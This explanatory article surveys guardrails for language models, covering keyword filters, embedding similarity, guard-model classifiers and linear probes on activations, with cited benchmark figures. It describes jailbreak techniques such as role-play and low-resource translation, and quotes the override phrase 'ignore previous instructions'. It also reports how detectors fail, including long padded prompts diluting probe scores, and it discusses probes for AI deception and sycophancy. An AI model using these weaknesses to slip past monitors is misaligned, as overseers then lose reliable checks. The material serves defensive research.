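# Meaning-based guardrails for language models that read internal representations

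## How keyword filters, text classifiers and internal-state detectors differ

A guardrail for a large language model is a check that runs while the model is in use and can change what happens next, for example by blocking a request, replacing an answer, or sending the exchange to a human reviewer. Guardrails supplement any training the developer did to make the model refuse dangerous requests, and they leave the model itself unchanged. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against misuse, define a guardrail as a function that takes a piece of content and returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's response. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), a tutorial for an open-source toolkit, counts any function that gives a yes or no about some text as a guardrail, including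 one that only checks whether the text is longer than 100 characters.

A guardrail can check the user's prompt, the model's response, or the numbers that the model computes between the two. Checking the prompt avoids generating an answer that nobody will see, but the check can't take into account how the model would respond. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) scored both prompts and answers for harmfulness using Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question, and the two scores sometimes differed widely. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 as a prompt, enough to block it at a cut-off of 0.5, while the answer scored 0.03. A question about staging a massacre for a TV show scored 0.41, below the cut-off, but its answer scored 0.64. Checking the numbers inside the model requires access to them, which people who rent a closed model over the internet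 don't have.

### Jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy

A jailbreak is an input meant to get help that the model's developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play, split it into innocent-looking parts, or append a string of gibberish found by an optimisation algorithm. Wang and colleagues note that others translate the request into a language such as Zulu, where safety training tends to be weaker. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

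Keyword filters catch some jailbreaks because phrases like "ignore previous instructions" recur. They can't detect hallucinations, which need not contain any suspicious words. For example, "The Eiffel Tower dates from 1889" is true, but changing the year to 1905 makes it false. Detecting that error requires a trusted source to compare against, or some sign of what information the model has stored.

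Sycophancy is harder still to detect, because the label depends on what the model believes as well as on the text of its reply. "You're right, it was 1905" is an honest mistake if the model took 1905 to be correct all along, but sycophancy if it would have answered 1889 to anyone else. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) therefore describes two-stage test cases. Neutral questions first establish what the model believes about the tower's date, and then the user applies pressure with a statement such as "My boss says it was 1905."

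### Rules that match words and patterns

Three prompts make the differences between the checks easier to see:

- A programmer asks, "How do I kill a Python process?"
- A would-be burglar asks, "My neighbours are away until Sunday. How do I get in without anyone noticing, and what would sell fastest?"
- A moderator asks, "A user wrote 'go home, you vermin' under a photo. Help me word the report."

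A good guardrail stops the second and lets the other two through. The way each kind of check works determines how it would handle them, though individual products will differ. The two basic measures of a detector are recall, the share of true cases it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags.

A keyword filter triggers when a listed word or character pattern appears. With "kill" and "vermin" on the list, it blocks the programmer and the moderator but lets the burglar through because his question uses only ordinary words. An engineer can patch each mistake, for instance by allowing "kill" when "process" follows, but each patch adds another exception to the list.

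Exact matching is still the right tool when a response must never contain a specific string, such as a password or the name of an unreleased product. It finds every unaltered occurrence of the string, takes well under a millisecond, and gives the same verdict every time. It also logs which rule matched which characters, so its decisions can be explained more completely than those of any other kind of check.

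Keyword filters become unreliable when the list is meant to capture a meaning rather than exact words. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested several open-source detectors on prompt leaks, attacks that trick an application into printing its hidden instructions. The test set contained 11,000 working attacks and 1,000 ordinary requests. Pattern rules from the Vigil toolkit caught 24.8% of the attacks. A substring matcher from the Rebuff toolkit caught 33% and raised no false alarms. A language model that its developer had trained as an attack classifier caught 98.6%, with false alarms on 5.0% of the ordinary requests. At a stricter setting, it caught 96.8%, with false alarms on 1.4%.

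The pattern rules worked roughly as intended. They target phrases like "ignore previous instructions", and only three of the eleven attack types contained such a phrase in plain spelling, so the rules could be expected to catch at most about 27%. They caught fewer because some attacks used the word "disobey", which the list didn't include. Word lists can also produce false positives. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used a list of 14 phrases to detect automatically whether a model had refused to answer, and it misclassified a valid reply about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

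A detector can beat a word list without modelling meaning. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, tested detectors for prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions. His 75 handwritten patterns caught 14.1% of attacks. A simple classifier that assigns weights to fragments of three to five characters caught 96.0% of the 248 attacks in the test set, in under a millisecond. Prompt Guard 2, a small language model Meta built for this task, caught 44.4% and took a median of 49 milliseconds. The fragment classifier raised more false alarms, flagging 31 of 276 harmless texts compared with Prompt Guard 2's 14. Most of the gap between the patterns and the best detector came from learning thousands of weights for spelling features from carefully matched examples.

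The comparison favors the winning classifier, because Corll built it and trained it on data he had curated in the same way as the test set, while he used Prompt Guard 2 off the shelf. One of the figures also cannot be right as stated. Corll reports that 99.2% of the patterns' alarms were correct, but the patterns caught 14.1% of 248 attacks, which is 35. With 35 correct alarms, the share is 100% if there were no false alarms and at most 97.2% if there were any. The patterns' low recall is consistent with what Gakh and Bahsi found, so the overall conclusion probably still holds.

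### Similarity between text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A guardrail can store the embeddings of known attacks and compare each new prompt with them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Both toolkits in Gakh and Bahsi's study include such a check. Vigil's check flags a prompt if any stored attack is closer to it than a set distance, and Rebuff's check takes the highest similarity among the 20 nearest stored texts.

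This catches rewordings. If the store holds a few burglary questions, the one about the neighbours will probably land near them even though they share no telling words. So might a question from someone locked out of their own house who wants to get in quietly, because the embedding captures topic at least as much as intent. Whether the programmer is flagged depends on what else is in the store. The moderator is likely to be flagged, since much of the message is the abuse itself. An attack unlike anything in the store gets through.

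The main argument for using embeddings is speed. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) argues that real-time systems need a verdict within 100 milliseconds, while large models acting as judges are slow and cloud services add network delay. The method also identifies the stored attack that the prompt most resembles, which partly explains the verdict, but it does not show which aspect of the prompt produced the resemblance.

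Vigil also uses embeddings to compare each prompt with the model's response, on the theory that an attack and its answer differ more in meaning than an ordinary question and its answer. When Gakh and Bahsi tested this, the scores for harmless prompts were scattered across the whole range from 0 to 1, and they found no usable cut-off.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier, or guard model, is a second model that processes the text of an exchange and outputs a judgement. Meta's Llama Guard is an early and widely used example. Another is Qwen3Guard, from the developers of the Qwen models. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark that uses Qwen3Guard, the model comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and outputs a label (safe, unsafe or controversial), a category of harm and, for responses, whether the assistant refused. This version judges a response only once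 it is complete. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also describes a streaming version that judges each piece of the response as the assistant generates it, so the application can cut the response off midway.

A guard model reads the whole sentence, so it has a fair chance of blocking the burglar's request and allowing the programmer's. The XSTest benchmark tests this with 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe counterparts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts. Jev, at its default setting, blocked 24 of the 250 (9.6%), including a question about choking an opponent in judo, which it scored at 0.88.

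The moderator remains a hard case because people who report, rebut or study abuse often mention it. Philosophers of language distinguish mentioning a word from using it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave several classifiers hateful statements together with replies that argued against them. The Toxigen classifier flagged 24% of the replies as hate speech, the Perspective service's toxicity score flagged 20%, and GPT-4 flagged 9%. Across both hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies on which it had also confused use with mention, and 4.5% of the others.

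Newer models still have this problem. Corll collected 2,386 documents that quote or discuss attacks, such as security white papers, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3% of them. His own fragment classifier flagged 51.9%. Prompt Guard 2, a language model, takes milliseconds longer and made fewer errors on these documents, but still too many to be usable.

Guard models can detect more than harmful content. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes how the company trained its Granite Guardian models to detect hallucinated responses as well, including in applications that retrieve documents for the model to answer from. In those applications, the classifier can compare the answer with the retrieved documents. Given the answer alone, it would have to rely on facts learned in training. It has even less evidence for detecting sycophancy, since the transcript may not show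 what the assistant would have told someone else.

Text classifiers require running a second model. Prompt Guard 2 is tiny by current standards, yet in Corll's tests one request in twenty took longer than 324 milliseconds. Guard models with billions of parameters need more hardware. Text classifiers also explain little about their decisions. A category such as "violent acts" narrows down what went wrong but does not identify the phrase or the reasoning behind it.

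A general-purpose chat model used as the judge can explain its decisions in writing, but this approach introduces new weaknesses. When Gakh and Bahsi used GPT-3.5 this way, some attacks hijacked the judge too, and it replied "Absolutely sure" where the program expected a score. The judge's accuracy also depends heavily on how its instructions are worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one judge's recall on a class of hidden attacks ranged from 11% to 93% across four versions of the instructions, and its false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%.

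### Detectors on the model's own activations

The fourth kind of check depends on what happens inside a language model. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists, with each layer updating a token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. The word "kill" starts with the same list in every sentence, and the lists for the tokens after it gradually take on information about who or what is to be killed. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

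One can treat an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the points for harmful requests tend to lie on one side and those for harmless requests on the other, an arrow from the second group towards the first gives a direction for "harmful". Call the direction w and a new activation h. The score is then the projection

s = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆,

which grows the further the activation lies along the arrow, and the detector fires when s passes a set value. A small classifier trained to find such a direction from labelled examples is called a probe.

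*GUARD-SLM* (2026) describes how an internal-state detector works in use. The model processes the prompt once, as it would anyway. The detector takes the activation of the last token at a chosen layer, rescales it with stored averages, and passes it to the classifier. If the classifier labels the prompt malicious, the system refuses before the model generates any text. Otherwise, the model continues from the computation it has already done. A linear probe adds a few thousand multiplications, compared with the billions that a separate guard model performs.

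At the last token of the programmer's question, the activation already reflects the words "Python process", so it should lie far from the activations of violent requests. The burglar's question should score high whatever words it uses, because its activation also reflects the meaning of the whole question. The moderator's message quotes abuse and asks to report it. Access to the model's internals does not by itself separate quoted abuse from actual abuse, so the message's score will depend on whether the training examples included both kinds.

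There is also no single direction for "bad". *NeuroFilter* (2026) looked for attempts to extract private information from AI agents and found that the direction for violations in an insurance setting was nearly at right angles to the one for violations in a scheduling setting. A general harmfulness probe did poorly on the insurance cases. So a detector can miss a harm that the model represents well, because the detector wasn't trained to read that direction.

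Evidence conflicts on which layer to read. In *NeuroFilter*, the gap between malicious and benign prompts generally widened in later layers. Rahman (2026), in *Truth Lies Deep*, reports the opposite for harmful requests wrapped in innocent framings such as film scripts and classroom role-plays. Probes at early layers of three small models detected 58–65% of these requests, while detection at the final layer fell to 18% on one model and 22% on another. Rahman suggests that later layers absorb the innocent framing and the signal of harm fades. This is plausible, but the test used only 100 prompts, and the paper gives no false positive rate for the early probes, so they may also flag many harmless prompts.

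A probe does not necessarily detect harmful prompts better than a text classifier, even though it takes little compute and reads the model's internal activations. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that Llama Guard caught 97.4% of ordinary harmful prompts, while the activation classifier caught 69.7%. Each probe is also trained for a specific model, so a new version of the model needs a new probe. The probe's output is a single number, which is harder to explain than a keyword match or even a category label. This is one reason for the interest in sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a small number of features that people can try to label.

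### Thresholds and rare events

All these detectors except simple rules produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. With a threshold of 0.5 on Jev's prompt score, Cognetti and Krishnamachari cut the share of harmful prompts that got an answer from 73.2% to 2.4%, while refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.765 reduced refusals of safe prompts to 4.0%, but 4.6% of harmful prompts got an answer. XSTest is deliberately full of alarming words, so neither refusal rate predicts how often ordinary users would be refused.

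A threshold that works well on one set of prompts can also do worse on another. When the same pair chose a threshold to keep refusals of safe prompts under 10% on part of their data, the rate on the rest was 14%.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss every attack when the false positive rate must be low. For example, if 1% of harmless prompts score above every attack and the other 99% score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.99. But any threshold that keeps the false positive rate below 1% is also above every attack's score, so recall is zero. Buyers therefore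 need to know the recall at a false positive rate that is acceptable for their application.

The share of alarms that are real is usually much lower than people expect, because most traffic is harmless. For example, if 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are real. If the false positive rate drops to 0.05% and recall stays the same, false alarms fall to about 500 and roughly one alarm in seven is real.

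*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that HERALD, a detector that follows activations across layers, raises false alarms on fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average over seven sets of tasks. The average is this low largely because HERALD raised no false alarms on program code and school mathematics. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions that is probably the closest of the seven to everyday chat, the rate ranged from 2.9% to 6.1% depending on the model. At 5%, a million harmless exchanges would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

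Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. In *ExpGuard* (2026), a benchmark of specialised professional topics, a guard model called Aegis-Guard-D caught 75.4% of harmful prompts at a 5% false positive rate and 43.5% at 1%. Keeping recall at 90% with a 0.05% false positive rate is therefore a demanding target, and many studies have too little data to check whether a detector meets it. At that rate, Gakh and Bahsi's 1,000 harmless requests would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need to run about 6,000 harmless examples without a false alarm.

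## Building a probe on a model's activations

Building a probe takes six steps: state the question, collect labelled examples, record the model's activations on them, choose a layer, train a classifier, and combine its scores for individual tokens into one verdict. Training the classifier takes little compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, in at most two hours on one GPU. Most of the difficulty is in collecting the examples and combining the scores.

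### The question and the examples

The question needs a yes-or-no answer that careful people would mostly agree on. "Is this prompt bad?" is too vague. The answer to "Is the user asking for help with a crime?" is yes for the burglar and no for the programmer and the moderator. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, where the model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. That definition is fuzzy, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the stakes of each training example from 1 to 10. They dropped examples rated 4 to 7 and those on which GPT-4o reported low confidence.

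The two groups of examples should differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible, because the probe will learn to use any difference that separates the labels. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes messages, particular words gave away the label too often. They then had GPT-4o write pairs of situations on the same subject, such as a class that discovers a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea and a class that loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o next wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to make the two as similar as possible. The messages covered four languages and a range of tones, lengths and styles. Finally, the team removed messages that contained many giveaway words.

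This produced about 8,000 messages, but it didn't remove every shortcut. A classifier that only counts words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, using words such as "crisis" for high stakes and "delightful" for low. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that phrases like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the probe's score even when the situation was serious.

The harmless examples need to include some that look harmful. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes for Google's Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Besides everyday chat and coding, their harmless examples include "hard negatives", such as requests to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a known software flaw or to check the user's own code for vulnerabilities. Without these, a probe could do well in training just by detecting that a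 request is about cybersecurity.

Honest agreement and sycophantic flattery can look identical. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, therefore made 29% of their non-sycophantic replies cases where the user was right and the assistant agreed. A probe that detects only agreement would misclassify these replies as sycophantic.

### Recording activations and choosing a layer

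The builder now runs the model over every example and saves the activations. The model doesn't need to generate anything. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of data and activations for less than $10 a month.

The recording should exclude tokens that give away the label. In Bajwa and Poesio's examples of deception, an instruction tells the assistant to be either honest or deceptive, and the assistant then begins to state a fact, using the same words in both cases. Bajwa and Poesio recorded activations only on the tokens of the statement, because a probe with access to the instruction could just detect the word "deceptive".

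This precaution is limited because activations also reflect earlier tokens, so the probe may still detect the instruction indirectly. The results are consistent with this. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 AUROC on a new test set in which the honest and deceptive examples again differed only in their instructions. On another set, where the answers themselves differed, the best probe scored 0.706.

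Builders usually choose a layer by cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, five parts, train a probe for each layer on four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. They then pick the layer with the best average score. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80. For the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They suggest that the model needs more layers to represent more complex properties such as sycophancy, where it has to combine the assistant's stance with the truth of the user's claim.

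Cross-validation helps choose a layer only if the task is hard enough. On Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, so the choice of layer 12 is weak evidence of which layer would work best on new data. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes classifiers that avoid this choice by combining the tokens within each layer and then combining the layers, with either fixed or learned weights.

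### Training the classifier

A linear probe takes the projection w · h, where the numbers in w are its learned weights, adds a constant b, and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It maps a sum of 0 to 0.5, large positive sums to values near 1, and large negative sums to values near 0. For Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers, the probe has 8,193 learned values.

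The standard training method is logistic regression. For an example with label y (1 for yes, 0 for no), the loss is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

If the correct answer is yes, the loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.3 for a prediction of 0.1. Each training step changes w in proportion to (y − p)h, so the examples that the probe gets most wrong change the weights most. With thousands of weights and few examples, many directions will separate the training data perfectly, including some that reflect chance patterns in that data. Builders therefore usually add a penalty for large weights.

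A simpler method is the difference of means. It takes the average activation of the positive examples, μ₊, and subtracts the average of the negative ones, μ₋:

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's requires no training loop, and with matched pairs it cancels out whatever the two members of each pair share. A natural cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. But the method doesn't account for how widely examples scatter around those averages, so an activation value that varies widely in both groups gets the same weight as a steady one with the same average gap. Logistic regression can learn to discount the noisier value.

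Neither logistic regression nor difference of means is better on every task. On test data unlike the training data, Bajwa and Poesio's best logistic-regression probes beat their best difference-of-means probes for deception (0.722 against 0.696 AUROC) and high stakes (0.774 against 0.737). For sycophancy, a difference-of-means probe scored highest, at 0.879. Either method can also use sparse autoencoder features as input instead of raw activations.

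Other details of training matter less. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starting points. Using the starting point that did best on validation data, rather than a typical one, lowered test error by a median of 0.003. Replacing a linear probe that averages over tokens with their best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025. Much of what is new in that design is how it combines the tokens.

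### Combining the token scores

The probe scores each token, and a pooling rule turns those scores into one decision about the whole text. As a toy example, suppose each activation has three numbers instead of thousands, and the probe has w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. The text has six tokens, and the third and fourth form its only harmful phrase.

| Token | Activation h | Score w · h + b |
|---|---|---|
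| 1 | (0.5, 1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | −1.5 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.0 |
| 4 | (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 |
| 5 | (0.2, 1, 0) | −1.6 |
| 6 | (0.5, 1.5, 0) | −1.5 |

For the third token, the sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 2.0, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.88. If the detector fires above 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the verdict depends entirely on the pooling rule:

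| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | score of token 6 | −1.5 | No |
| Mean | −2.1 / 6 | −0.35 | No |
| Maximum | highest single score | 2.0 | Yes |
| Rolling mean over two tokens | (2.0 + 1.5) / 2, the best of five windows | 1.75 | Yes |
| Attention | weight 0.4 on tokens 3 and 4, 0.05 on each of the others | 1.12 | Yes |

Last-token pooling fails when the relevant evidence appears earlier in the text and the model has not carried it forward to the end. It did consistently poorly in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. But it performed best on Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, where the replies follow a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in…" and the word at the end determines whether the reply is sycophantic. Averaging over the template diluted the signal from that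 word.

Mean pooling dilutes the signal from any short harmful passage in a longer text. When Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in very long prompts full of code, their mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of them. The mean works better when the evidence is spread throughout the text, as with signs that a situation is high-stakes.

Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, but a single stray token can trigger a false alarm, and longer texts contain more tokens. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, the detector fires on 1% of harmless texts with 100 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. Training also has to match the way token scores are combined. When *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used directions fitted on last tokens to score every token and kept the maximum, AUROC was up to 0.10 lower than when scoring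 the last token alone.

A rolling mean averages the scores within a short window, slides the window along the text, and keeps the highest average. One stray token is no longer enough to produce a high score, but a harmful phrase still is. The window length is a compromise, since a very short window behaves like the maximum and a very long one like the mean. McKenzie and colleagues used 40 tokens, and their rolling probe still did worse overall than probes that weigh the entire conversation. Evidence spread thinly across the text may never produce a high average in any one window.

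Attention pooling learns which tokens to count. It adds a second learned vector, q, and gives token t the weight

aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ),

where the sum runs over all tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The final score is the weighted average of the token scores. This was the best rule on McKenzie and colleagues' development data, though only slightly better than the mean, and the mean did best when they had few training examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that attention did consistently worse than the mean when one class was much rarer than the other in training. If harmful examples are rare, training may do little to teach q which tokens reveal them.

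Attention doesn't fully prevent dilution either. In the toy example, each harmful token counts eight times as much as a harmless one. The harmless tokens score −1.4 on average. With 20 of them instead of four, the weighted average drops to 0 and the detector no longer fires. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 88% of the attacks buried in long prompts. A version that applies attention weights within rolling windows of ten tokens missed 3%.

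No single pooling rule suits every target. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance topics. *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 rules, including averages over only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A builder should compare a few rules on held-out texts with the same lengths and formats as real traffic.

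The threshold is set last because each pooling rule produces scores on a different scale. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by weighting each type of error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a hard negative. They used these weights because real attacks are very rare.

### From synthetic training data to real conversations

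McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes only on the synthetic messages and tested them on six other datasets, including medical reports, conversations with a chatbot about harmful requests, and posts about mental health. The attention probe on Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.916 AUROC, about as good as medium-sized language models prompted or trained to do the same job. A classifier using word statistics did much worse, so the probe must have learned more than the vocabulary of the synthetic messages.

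At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm affects the user directly. They see the probe as a first filter that runs at a false positive rate of 20–40% and passes suspicious cases to a monitor requiring more compute.

Real traffic would probably be harder still. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and human annotators mostly agreed with the labels. But the team again removed ambiguous conversations, so the test lacks the borderline cases that a deployed detector must handle. The probe also made crude mistakes. It classified a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". It gave a lower score to a request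 for ways to harass people when the user first asked for a Barcelona itinerary.

Adding as few as 32 real labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would run improved its performance considerably, and with more of them it outperformed the best prompted model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. It therefore makes sense to train on synthetic data first, then label a small sample of real traffic and continue training on it.

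Bajwa and Poesio's results suggest that the method doesn't automatically work as well in a new setup. They reused the synthetic messages to train probes on Llama 3.1 8B, and their attention probe scored 0.755 on the chatbot conversations, where McKenzie and colleagues' probe on the 70B model had scored about 0.96. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the gap is due to the smaller model. But McKenzie and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, and it averaged 0.887 over the six datasets, only 0.029 below their probe on the 70B model, so model size probably explains only part of the gap. Bajwa and Poesio also used at most 3,000 of the messages and left out the fixed tokens that mark the turns of a chat, and either choice might have contributed.

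### Why reusing activations is cheap

A probe on Llama 3.3 70B scores one token with 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations. A language model needs about two operations per parameter per token, so a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many as the probe. For a conversation of 500 tokens, the probe performs about 8 million operations and the monitor 8 trillion. A monitor as large as the 70-billion-parameter model itself would need over 8 million times as many operations as the probe.

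This comparison counts only the extra work because it assumes the model is already producing activations as it answers the user. That holds for a company that runs its own model. A customer who rents a closed model would have to run a second, open model on the same text and read its activations instead, which adds a full pass through that second model.

At that point the efficiency advantage is gone, and one could simply prompt the second model for a classification. McKenzie and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, but their paper gives the prompted model's average AUROC as 0.877 in one place and 0.916 in another. The probe's 0.887 lies between the two, so it's unclear which approach is more accurate.

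### Choosing between text and internals

A text classifier may be more accurate than a probe, even when the developer has free access to the activations. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared the two directly and ran separate experiments on steering and blocking. They trained four probes on layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, using 20,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter text classifier on the same data, and used a second text classifier, the 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard, without further training.

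The experiment used 918 responses that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote under two jailbreaks. One asks the model to play an amoral adviser, and the other forbids it from using the usual refusal phrases. Guan and colleagues set aside 89 responses to choose thresholds and tested on the remaining 829. In the table, the brackets beside each recall figure show the actual false positive rate on the test set.

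| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at a 1% target | Recall at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% (3.9%) | 98.6% (19.0%) |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7% (2.5%) | 95.4% (10.4%) |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% (6.8%) | 96.2% (12.2%) |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5% (3.9%) | 96.8% (14.5%) |
| Trained text classifier | 0.995 | 92.8% (0.2%) | 98.3% (6.2%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% (2.1%) | 96.8% (5.6%) |

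The mean probe (0.982) ranked a safe response above a harmful one over four times as often as Qwen3Guard (0.996) did. The trained text classifier is the fairest comparison because it learned from the same examples as the probes, and it beat all four of them. So on this task there is no sign that the activations held useful evidence beyond what was in the text. This is unsurprising, since harm is usually evident from a finished response. Sycophancy and hallucination may not be as evident from the text.

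A threshold can miss its target false positive rate by a wide margin. The mean probe's highest recall, 98.6%, came with false alarms on 19.0% of safe responses, almost four times the target. Guan and colleagues note that they had only 51 safe responses for choosing thresholds, so the rate could only move in steps of about 2 percentage points. That probably isn't the full explanation. If the 51 were an independent random sample, a threshold with a true false positive rate of 19% would flag two or fewer of them less than once in 500 tries. The researchers kept responses to the same prompt together when they split the data, so the 51 may have been less varied than an independent sample of that size. Every prompt in the test was a jailbreak, so these rates don't show how often the monitors would flag ordinary conversations.

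Guan and colleagues also ran the monitors while the response was still in progress, checking after every 32 characters. They set new thresholds with a target false-alarm rate of 5% on safe responses.

| Monitor | Harmful responses caught | Typical point of first alarm | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 90.8% | 29.1% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |
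| Rolling probe | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Trained text classifier | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

The trained text classifier was nearly perfect on finished responses but caught little more than half of the harmful responses in this test. Qwen3Guard caught the most and raised the alarm earliest. The rolling probe caught nearly as many and had the fewest false alarms, but the test included only 172 safe responses, on which the probe raised three false alarms and Qwen3Guard ten. The point of first alarm is a median over the responses that each monitor caught, and it doesn't show whether the alarm came before the harmful content.

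The rolling probe did this with about 4.5 million extra operations per response, compared with 3.4 trillion for Qwen3Guard. That is a strong argument for the probe if an operator runs the model and wants to check every response as it appears. On this evidence, the text classifier is the better choice when accuracy matters more than saving computation.

The case for probes was weaker when another model had written the responses. Guan and colleagues fed responses from two smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and applied the same probes to its activations, as a customer of a closed model might do. On responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rolling probe did reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.962 against 0.978 for Qwen3Guard, a trained text classifier. On responses from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out hidden reasoning before it answers, the probe fell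 to 0.887, while Qwen3Guard reached 0.955. As a live monitor, the mean probe caught only 2.4% of the smaller model's harmful responses. This method also uses about eight times as much computation per token as Qwen3Guard, because the text passes through 32 billion parameters instead of 4 billion.

With the reasoning model, Guan and colleagues could also test whether a monitor can predict a harmful answer before the answer begins. From the prompt alone, the text classifiers did no better than guessing. The rolling probe, applied to activations from the hidden reasoning, reached 0.696 AUROC, but when the text classifiers were given the reasoning as well, the better one reached 0.672. When the comparison was limited to answers to the same prompt, Qwen3Guard scored 0.798 and the best probe 0.611. Most of the probe's advantage seems to have come from access to the reasoning, which a text classifier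 could use at least as well. The activations came from a different model than the one doing the reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether a probe on the reasoning model itself would do better.

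## Using sparse autoencoder features as the detector's input

The score of a probe on raw activations is hard to explain because it combines thousands of numbers that mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the activations into features, many of which people can label. Researchers hoped that a detector built on these features would be easier to check than a raw probe and would cope better with new kinds of data. There is some evidence that it is easier to check, but most published comparisons on new kinds of data favour the raw probe. The main exception is a detector of personal data that the Japanese company Rakuten runs in production.

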